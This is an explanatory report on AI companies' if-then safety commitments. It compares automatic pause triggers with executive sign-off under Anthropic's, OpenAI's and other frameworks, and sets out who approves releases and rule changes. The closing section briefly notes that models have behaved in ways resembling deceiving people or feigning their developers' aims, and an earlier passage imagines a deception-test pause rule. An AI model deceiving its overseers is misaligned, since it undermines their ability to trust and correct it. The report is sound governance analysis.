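# Automatic Triggers and Human Sign-off in AI Companies' Commitments to Pause or Deploy

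## What a conditional commitment contains

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents, usually called safety frameworks, that set out what they will do if one of their models turns out to be dangerous. The central promises are conditional commitments, also known as if-then commitments, which take the form "if X happens, we will do Y." In a typical commitment, if a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the company will not release it until safeguards are in place.

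Suppose a company promises to stop a release if a model's test results are bad. The wording of such promises often allows two readings: bad results stop the release automatically, or they go to an executive, who weighs them and decides whether to stop it. All similar commitments raise the same question of whether the response follows once a model meets the condition or whether someone decides again.

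### Where the form comes from

The first policy of this kind was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in September 2023. It set out a series of "AI safety levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for their level. It credited the approach to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR.

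OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks, and in May 2024 sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the same general scheme at a summit in Seoul. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company committed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to write down what it would do when a model reached one. It would continue developing and deploying the model only if it assessed that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

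The commitments are voluntary. In the UK government's official announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise to halt models that present extreme risks until they can make them safe. The halt depends on an assessment that the companies reserved for themselves.

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on conditional commitments, described them in general terms in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In his formula, if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the company delays deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. He thought such commitments were appealing partly as a compromise. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can expect serious precautions soon, while people who doubt they will ever arrive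 give up little beyond the cost of running tests. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises alone to keep risks low, and he allowed that early ones might contain an escape clause for when a competitor that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, by METR's count. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight. Two months later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, described if-then commitments as "conditional protocols that trigger specific responses" when models reach thresholds fixed beforehand. In one framework listed in that report, from the chip maker NVIDIA, the response to a high risk score is a request for a manager's or a committee's approval,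 although the word "trigger" suggests something automatic.

### Four decisions

To keep the promise about the novice and the weapon, a company has to set the threshold, determine whether a model has crossed it, start the response, and eventually end the response. For each of these four steps, it can write a rule in advance or leave the decision to a person at the time, so a commitment can be automatic at some steps and require human judgment at others.

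A conditional commitment needs a threshold that specifies how much help a model would have to give, and to what sort of novice. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer offers an unusually concrete one. His malicious novice has a college education, no deep expertise in the field, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His follow-up paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposes tests for whether a danger deserves a threshold. Cheap precautions should not be enough to deal with the danger, since a company could take those at once. The danger should also carry a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than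 $10 billion. Karnofsky concedes that judgement calls about likelihood and tolerance for risk will always play a large part.

People therefore set most thresholds, but with varying precision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's threshold as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. xAI would accept a model for deployment if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. People chose both thresholds, but whoever applies OpenAI's has to decide what "meaningful" means, and so sets part of the threshold after the model already exists. A threshold can also move without anyone revising the rule. Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised to test for dangerous capabilities before it released any model that exceeded the current frontier of coding performance, and that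 frontier shifts whenever a competitor publishes a better model.

It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to give novices the model and basic equipment and see whether they make and release a weapon. Companies could have volunteers attempt laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, but more often they ask the model questions about biology. Answering these questions is much easier than advising a real attempt, so a model that fails is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be near it. Companies therefore leave a buffer and respond when the capability seems close. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training compute adjusted for better methods) and aimed for its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective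 compute at which a model would become dangerous.

Specialists can weigh such results case by case, or the company can adopt a rule for reading them. The Emirati company G42, in the text METR collected, presumed a model to be below the threshold if it scored worse on relevant benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators had already placed definitely below it. Karnofsky suggested a more cautious rule. He would use the hardest feasible test, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model did well, one should assume a strong possibility that it had the dangerous capability and act accordingly, despite the remaining doubt. Something similar has happened in practice. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out their having crossed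 a threshold. The developers strengthened their safeguards as a precaution, without waiting for a positive finding.

A conditional commitment also determines how the response starts. In the wording METR collected, Amazon committed that if a model met the threshold and the company's safeguards could not deal with the risk, it "will not deploy the model until" it had found and added better ones. Once the company has made those two findings, withholding the model requires no further decision. At Meta, a leadership team reviewed the risk that remained after mitigation and chose whether to ask for more testing, require more mitigation or approve the release.

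A company faces the same choice when deciding how a pause ends. It can name a restart condition, which must be met before the paused activity resumes, or leave the restart to somebody's discretion. Even a restart condition may require someone's judgment. "Safeguards are in place" could mean that engineers have switched on a listed set of filters, which anyone can check. It could also mean that the filters are good enough to defeat a determined novice, in which case somebody has to assess how well they work.

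The training procedure in Anthropic's first policy shows how separate the four decisions can be. Suppose the model that might help our novice crosses an evaluation threshold halfway through its training. If Anthropic already had the security measures for the next safety level, it would activate them and continue training. If it did not, it would pause training before staff analysed whether the test had been too cautious. If they concluded that it had, they would design new tests and amend the policy before training resumed. If they concluded that the model was close to the danger, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next level, amended the policy and put the required security in place. The board of directors had to approve any amendment, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's governance.

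So a rule started the pause, staff could revise the finding behind it, and the restart depended partly on fixed conditions and partly on the board. In the worst case, where the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A group including the chief executive and the head of information security would meet to decide whether to delete them. The procedure as a whole combined automatic steps with human decisions, so it does not need to be classified as one or the other.

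### "If" and "only if"

A conditional commitment can state a sufficient condition or a necessary one, and the two are easily confused. If a company promises to withhold a model *if* it can help a novice build a weapon, that capability is sufficient for withholding the model. The promise doesn't cover other models, which the company may also withhold for its own reasons. A company that promises to release a model *only if* safeguards are in place has made safeguards necessary for release, but it hasn't promised to release every model that has them.

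"Unless" and "until" usually state a necessary condition, as "only if" does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless" the company had implemented measures to keep the risk acceptable. In conversation, people tend to infer that meeting the condition is also enough. A child who may not go out until her room is tidy will feel cheated if she tidies it and her parents then tell her to do her homework first. Strictly speaking, they never said that tidying was enough, though she had some reason to think so.

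A gate is a check that a model must pass before the company takes some step. In our example, the test of the safeguards is a gate before release. A check is a gate whether or not the company also requires other things before taking the step.

### Triggers, signatures and silence

An automatic trigger, as used here, is a rule that requires a particular response to a finding without further approval. People can carry out every step themselves. For example, three biologists may argue for a week about whether the model has crossed the threshold, and an engineer may have to cancel the launch by hand. The trigger is still automatic if the engineer needs nobody's permission to act once the biologists have reached their conclusion.

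Under sign-off, by contrast, a step may not go ahead unless a named person or body approves it at the time. The effect of this requirement depends on which step needs approval. Suppose bad results arrive while the executive who must sign is on a long flight. If the company needs her signature to release the model, the model stays unreleased. If it needs her signature to cancel a scheduled release, the release goes ahead. Both arrangements put a human in charge, but they have opposite defaults, meaning opposite outcomes when nobody decides.

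Companies also speak of escalation, which means referring a matter to a higher body. That body may be notified, give advice or have to approve, and the frameworks that METR gathered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain examples of each. At Amazon, the team that ran the tests had to report any result above a threshold to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. That duty to report does not by itself stop anything, though Amazon's leadership had separate powers of approval before a launch. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group advised on safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone he designated, made the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decided whether to approve a recommendation to deploy.

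If a commitment only requires a model's results to be sent to someone, the launch can proceed even if that person never reads them. If it requires that the person be consulted, the launch must wait for their opinion, but the decision-maker can reject it. The person can block the launch only if the commitment requires their approval. In NVIDIA's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, the requirements depended on the model's risk score. For the lowest scores, the engineering teams documented their results. For the two highest, the framework specified who had to approve and left the decision to them. The second-highest score required a detailed risk assessment and the approval of a business unit leader, and the highest required the approval of an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee.

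## Who must approve what under the frameworks and laws in force

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive normally makes the final decision on releasing a model that could cause severe harm, though at Anthropic he shares that decision with a second officer and at OpenAI he may delegate it. The companies differ more in what their boards must approve, when a pause is required, and who can change the rules.

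### Anthropic until February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force from May 2025 until February 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for most decisions under it. The officer is an employee whose job is to ensure that the company follows the policy.

If Anthropic had built the model that might help a novice make a weapon, staff would have tested it and written a report arguing that it fell safely below the threshold. The two officers would then have decided whether the argument succeeded. If it failed, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

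The model would then have needed stronger safeguards against misuse and theft of its weights. Staff would have described these safeguards in another report, and the same two officers would have decided whether they were good enough. If they were, and if a follow-up assessment showed that the model did not need even stricter safeguards, Anthropic could proceed with deployment and training. The officers had to share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". Neither body had to approve the decision, although the notice gave them a chance to object.

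If the safeguards weren't ready, the officers could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as having a weaker model answer questions in the dangerous field. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model from use or, if the concern was theft, to delete its weights. It expected to need these steps only rarely.

Under a separate rule for training, Anthropic would compare any model in training with the one that needed better security. If the new model was at least as capable, the company said it "will pause training" until it had put the security standard in place and established that it was sufficient. The comparison alone triggered the pause automatically, but someone still had to judge whether the standard was sufficient before training could restart. The restart condition covered only security, so training could resume before the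 safeguards against misuse were ready.

The policy also had a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic broadened this exception. The 2023 policy had allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor was likely to bring about an imminent global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version introduced the broader exception. Because the footnote was attached to the rule requiring board approval for policy changes, the two officers probably could not have used the exception on their own.

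### Anthropic since February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the general promise to pause whenever the company could not keep its models' risks acceptable. Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, less careful developers might set the pace of AI development. It has since revised the policy four times, and the latest version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026.

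Anthropic now bases approval on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all the company's publicly available models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Company experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and about any deployment or development plans that depend on it.

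After approving the report, the two officers must promptly share it and their decisions with the board and the Trust. Under version 2.2, both bodies had to be told of a decision before the company moved forward, but the current wording no longer guarantees this.

Not every new model gets its own Risk Report. Anthropic could release the novice's model between reports, and would have to publish a separate analysis only if it judged the model significantly more capable than those whose risks it had already analysed publicly. The Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, would still have to approve the release, but the board ordinarily would not.

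The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. Suppose its safeguards would not reliably stop a determined novice, but two competitors already sell equally capable models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic could argue that its own release would add little danger, because the novice could use a competitor's model instead. If that kind of argument "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also explain in the report how the comparison with competitors affected the assessment, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

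This sign-off requirement lets the Trust, which otherwise receives information about such decisions, block one by withholding its approval. But someone must first decide whether the argument about competitors played a "major" role. The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgment calls about how to interpret it, so one of the two people whose authority this requirement limits may also decide whether the requirement applies.

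Outside reviewers publish their criticisms but have no vote. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers what the company calls "highly capable" models and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that the omissions are that serious. The Trust can also request a review at other times, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic asks for the reviewers' comments within 30 days of giving them the report, but it has not promised to wait for them before the board and the Trust decide.

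### When Anthropic must pause

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, it has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It then "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The obligation ends early if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

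In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and it will delay until it can. If one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but "will not necessarily delay".

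The definition of "highly capable" keeps both promises narrow. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, the automation of research is a plausible cause, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. A model could help a novice build a weapon long before it met either test. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards against that danger at least as strong as its existing ones, whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet even these unconditional promises.

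In every other case a pause is optional. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in circumstances its promises do not cover. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) explained that version 3.0 already let it pause whenever it thought fit, and that the April revision made this explicit.

Even the compulsory delays depend on findings that are difficult to make. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the competitive situations applies, and will have to use its best judgment. The first promise obliges it to delay only if it has "clear evidence" about its rivals' plans, so uncertainty favours continuing. Under version 2.2, by contrast, uncertainty about a model's capabilities had led to stronger safeguards.

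### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group advises the chief executive or his designee, who makes the decision. That person also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The members are leaders from across the company, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs.

For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. If a model scores that high, the group weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. It can then find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, which might include laboratory work or examination by outside experts.

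A model that gave a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon would reach OpenAI's High level. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group would examine those safeguards and recommend deployment, request more evidence of how well they work, or call for stronger ones or a more limited release. It promises to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

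OpenAI's chief executive can reject the group's recommendation or decide without its participation, since OpenAI specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster". If the group found the safeguards inadequate, that finding alone would not stop the launch. OpenAI makes a firm promise not to deploy without adequate safeguards, but the chief executive decides whether they are adequate.

A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course, but a launch can go ahead without the board's approval. Anthropic's board must approve any report that relies heavily on marginal risk before the report can take effect, so a launch that depends on such a report cannot go ahead until the board approves it.

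OpenAI has its own exception for marginal risk. If another developer releases a model at one of the dangerous levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions set more detailed limits than Anthropic's, but they do not require board approval.

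### OpenAI's Critical level

The Critical level, above High, covers capabilities that could create an entirely new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention. At this level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

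The wording makes the halt compulsory, but the restart condition is weak if taken literally, because a company can specify a safeguard by writing it down. A separate requirement partly fills this gap by obliging OpenAI to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while it develops a Critical model, even if it never plans to release the model. The framework contained no Critical standard when OpenAI published it in April 2025, and the company expected to update the text before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities and that the framework as a whole wasn't much of a commitment.

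In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its safety framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI appears not to have published the rewritten framework by early December, so the April 2025 text is the latest public version.

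Under newer practices that OpenAI describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside customers. OpenAI does not identify who conducts these reviews or who approves the results. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The 2025 framework is firmer and makes the group responsible for reviewing the evidence on every deployment the framework covers. The "may" is not good evidence that OpenAI has reduced the group's role, because a blog post may be worded more loosely than a policy.

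### Who may change the rules

A company can avoid a mandatory pause by amending the document that requires it, so who can amend that document matters as much as who can approve a release.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, when they approve the risk assessment | Safety Advisory Group assesses; chief executive or his designee has the final say |
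| **Who approves release** | The same two officers | The same two officers; board and Trust must also approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or his designee |
| **Board's ordinary role** | Hears before the company moves forward | Hears promptly after approval | Oversees through a committee; may reverse decisions |
| **Strongest wording on a pause** | "will pause training" | "will delay", in two competitive situations | "halt further development", at the Critical level |
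| **Who approves amendments** | Board, in consultation with the Trust | Board, in consultation with the Trust | Chief executive or his designee; board may reverse |

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments to the company's safety framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the same approval process as any other decision. The chief executive could therefore approve a change to the rule that required him to halt development, unless the board reversed him. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can only propose changes, and the board has to approve them.

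The board must consult the Trust about amendments to the policy but does not need its consent. As far as the policy itself goes, the board could therefore remove the rule that gives the Trust a veto over some Risk Reports, even if the Trust objected.

Anthropic amends its policy often, and issued five versions between late February and early July 2026. Most of the changes were modest, but the July revision altered the definition of a highly capable model, on which both promises to delay depend. Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed it enough that the overall rate stayed constant or fell. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. That reading can reasonably be defended, since Anthropic meant the threshold to capture runaway acceleration.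 Still, the revision shows that an amendment can change when a company must delay without changing the words "will delay".

Executives also controlled releases at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the framework texts that METR collected in 2025.

In their review of version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, Williams and Freund suggested that the company could strengthen these arrangements by requiring the board's sign-off before it deployed any model above a certain capability level, whatever argument it used to justify the release. They thought this would add relatively little burden and make the company meaningfully more accountable. Version 3.4 contains no such rule.

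### What the law adds

Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. A code of practice details how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the European act.

The European code allows a company to go ahead with a model only if the model's systemic risks, meaning its risks of large-scale harm, are judged acceptable. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with both the code and the Californian law. Under the framework, if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, and "may be deployed". OpenAI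 must also document why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that conclusion.

OpenAI itself judges whether to accept a model's risk, considering the scale and probability of the harm and leaving a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. If the European act covers the model and OpenAI later has reasonable grounds to think that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, it must reassess the model and update its report as appropriate.

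The legal framework covers smaller disasters than the voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, however, contains a stronger promise to stop than its legal framework. OpenAI describes the highest cybersecurity tier in the legal framework in almost the same words as the voluntary framework's Critical level, but without an instruction to halt development. A model in that tier falls under the general rule against deploying while the risk is unacceptable. When OpenAI (2026) announced the legal framework in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its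 approach and included practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its statutory obligations, so its promises to delay likewise appear in a voluntary document.

To comply with California's law, OpenAI says it publishes a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, produces a transparency report for each model the law covers, and reports critical safety incidents to the authorities. Williams and Freund write that the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. These duties make it easier for outsiders to examine a decision to deploy, but the company still makes that decision.

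OpenAI's account of the Californian and European rules does not identify any individual who must sign before a release; OpenAI writes "may be approved" without saying by whom. The responsible companies are OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risk, in the European Union. On who decides on deployment, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*, which assigns the decision to the chief executive or whomever he designates.

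## The case for a pause that triggers automatically

Under the frameworks now in force, a chief executive usually decides whether to hold back a dangerous model, and makes that decision when holding it back would hurt the company most. People who favour automatic triggers want the company to decide earlier and then keep to its decision.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a consensus paper by 25 researchers, called for "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". These policies were mainly meant for governments, with strict requirements that would take effect if AI advanced quickly and relax if it advanced slowly. Until regulation was complete, the paper called on companies to publish "detailed and independently scrutinized" if-then commitments. The proposal still left room for judgement, since developers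 would have to argue that their plans kept risks acceptable and somebody would have to assess the argument.

Holden Karnofsky describes a stricter version of this view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his commentary on Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy. He writes that many people worry AI companies will do the wrong thing under pressure and want them "to bind their future actions as rigidly and tightly as possible". Karnofsky disagrees, but there are several good arguments for the view.

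### Deciding before the pressure arrives

Suppose the company whose model might help a novice build a weapon has announced a launch date, and a rival releases a comparable model three weeks before it. Customers are waiting, and the executive who could stop the launch would have to justify stopping it to investors. These pressures give her reasons to read an ambiguous test result favourably, though they do not make the model any safer. The people who wrote the pause rule a year earlier had less reason to favour a launch, because they did not know which one the rule would stop.

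In an invented example, a company adopting the rule expects a pause to avoid harm worth 10 and to cost 6, for a net benefit of 4. When the pause is due, the cost feels like 12. An executive who is free to choose launches because 12 is more than 10. Whether her decision is better than the earlier one depends on who bears the extra 6.

| Who bears the extra cost of 6 | Value to everyone if the rule forces a pause | Value if the executive launches |
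|---|---|---|
| Only the executive or the company | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 |
| Everyone | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 |

If the company only loses customers to an equally careful rival, the rival gains what the company loses, and the rule makes the result better by 4. But if hospitals would have used the model to treat patients and now have to wait, the executive was right to count the extra loss, and the rule makes the result worse by 2.

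Nobody knows in advance which kind of extra cost will arise, but with these figures the rule is the better bet if the chance that it will be private is more than one in three. The argument for automatic triggers therefore holds if launch-day pressure misleads executives more often than it informs them, after weighting each case by its stakes. The rule also matters only when the pressure is strong enough to change the decision. If the cost had felt like 9, the executive would have paused without a rule.

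There is some evidence that the competitive pressure on labs is strong. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition acknowledging that no single lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". This does not establish that slowing alone would harm only the lab that did it, since some signatories may have believed it would hand the lead to someone less careful.

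UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a formal model by the political economist Dziuda and a co-author of races in which the first firm to finish wins an enormous reward. In the model, more firms make the race riskier because each has an incentive to cut corners to outpace the others. The winner alone gets the reward, while the harm falls on everybody. This result depends on the model's assumptions and does not measure how actual executives behave.

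### What outsiders can check

Paul Christiano, whom Anthropic credited with helping to develop its approach, defended such policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He valued Anthropic's first policy partly for its "concrete thresholds by which concrete actions must be taken". If a company states its conditions publicly, outsiders can debate whether they are adequate and press for better ones. Christiano admitted that the tests behind the thresholds were still rough, and he thought outsiders could not have confidence in Anthropic's security without more work on audits.

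A reader of another essay from that month, *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), proposed a specific rule based on two imaginary tests. ("RSP" stands for responsible scaling policy.) A company would stop scaling its model if the model scored above 20 on one deception test, and continue only once it scored below 10 on another, more conservative one. Anyone who had both scores could tell whether the company had kept its commitment.

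Most companies have not promised anything so easy to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they had a policy of pausing development until their controls were good enough. Four scored 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. xAI scored 50 percent, although it had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". It is hard to see how an outsider could show that xAI had broken that promise.

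xAI also set a numerical limit on MASK, a test of honesty on which a high score is bad. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the company released Grok Code Fast 1 with a score of 71.9 percent. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

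The number did not stop xAI from releasing the coding model, but it let critics compare the score with the limit and dispute the exemption. Model Republic did so, arguing that loss of control is, if anything, a greater danger in models that carry out tasks by themselves. Critics would have had much less to check if an executive had just judged the model honest enough. Even with a numerical limit, they depend on someone publishing an accurate score, and a company can follow its rule exactly while using a test that misses the danger.

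### Stops that others can plan around

If a company's staff know in advance what will trigger a pause, they can prepare. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky suggested that a company could forecast when its models would reach a threshold and work backwards to decide how many people it needed to build the safeguards. He cited Anthropic's statement that its security and other safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready. A company has less reason to do this hiring if it expects an executive to waive the requirement.

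Rival developers can also plan pauses in advance. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer pause certain work whenever one of its models failed tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told and would pause related work. Researchers would then analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and the developers would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. In the mildest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

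Such a scheme works only if the first company's pause is predictable. If rivals think its chief executive may change his mind next week, they would be foolish to stop. Dziuda and her co-author likewise found that firms can sometimes gain by credibly committing to develop more slowly and safely.

Competition law is another reason for a company to publish its own rule. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the central American antitrust provision applies to agreements between firms, so a unilateral pause raises little concern. Lawfare adds that the risk depends on how much commitment a scheme requires. A company can therefore announce in advance when it will stop and let its rivals draw their own conclusions, without negotiating a joint pause.

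However, a competitor that would rather win than be safe can use a published threshold to work out when to overtake. Predictability therefore helps much less against such a competitor than among rivals who want everyone to slow down but doubt that the others will.

Governments benefit more clearly, because if officials know that a certain test result will take a model off the market, they can arrange beforehand who will examine the model and what to tell the hospitals that rely on it. The trade site Times of AI reports that Anthropic has called for setting in advance both the conditions that would force developers to stop and the rules for resuming.

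### Who takes the blame

An executive who cancels a launch can be blamed for the lost sales. If her decision prevents a novice from using the model in an attack, nobody can prove that it did. She may believe that the model is dangerous and still hope that somebody else will stop the launch.

With an automatic trigger, she can tell the investors that the company adopted the rule last year and that the model failed the test, so she no longer has to defend the pause as her personal choice. The fear of blame is part of the private cost in the numerical example, so removing it brings her private cost closer to the cost that everyone bears.

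An automatic trigger can still expose people to blame if they have to judge whether the threshold has been crossed. If three biologists must decide this, and finding that the model has crossed it will stop the launch, people at the company may blame them. A numerical score protects people better than a standard such as "meaningful assistance", because nobody in particular has chosen the result.

### Conditional and immediate pauses

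In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, explained why companies should wait for a threshold before pausing, even if AI is dangerous enough to justify these rules. He argued that people who want a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably have some condition in mind for ending it. He said they should campaign for companies and governments to adopt that condition as policy, because a call for a pause without one is "nebulous and non-actionable". He also thought that companies and governments would give up possible future gains more readily than gains they already had.

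Christiano's defence was more reluctant. He thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause at once. But because the current risk was low, he found it defensible for companies to continue if they had a good enough plan for detecting and responding to greater danger. He also worried that if only Western companies paused large training runs while chip production continued, others would later catch up faster and development would move to places with looser rules. He estimated that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, though he clarified in the comments on his post that this assumed international regulation.

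Other supporters add that waiting to pause gives safety researchers more capable models to study, and that clearer evidence of danger might make people willing to pause for longer. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) also expected conditional pauses to attract broader support than immediate ones. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her.

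All of this assumes that the trigger will go off in time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that assumption, arguing that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments should set conservative limits now and stop "before dangerous AI systems have been trained". Christiano, by contrast, thought Anthropic's first threshold had a well over 90 percent chance of triggering before an irreversible catastrophe. This disagreement matters more than whether a pause should have conditions. A conditional pause offers most of the protection of stopping now, with fewer drawbacks, if tests give warning early enough. Otherwise, the company will stop too late even if it follows the trigger exactly.

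### Thresholds that models may already have passed

Some people who favour pausing now use the argument for conditional pauses against its supporters. They propose "retroactive if-then commitments", under which a company would honour today the thresholds it would have set several years ago. In 2020, a cautious researcher might well have said that developers should pause if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since behaved in ways that at least resemble this. Under the proposal, companies would therefore pause until safety researchers had agreed on the right precautions and the companies had fully implemented them.

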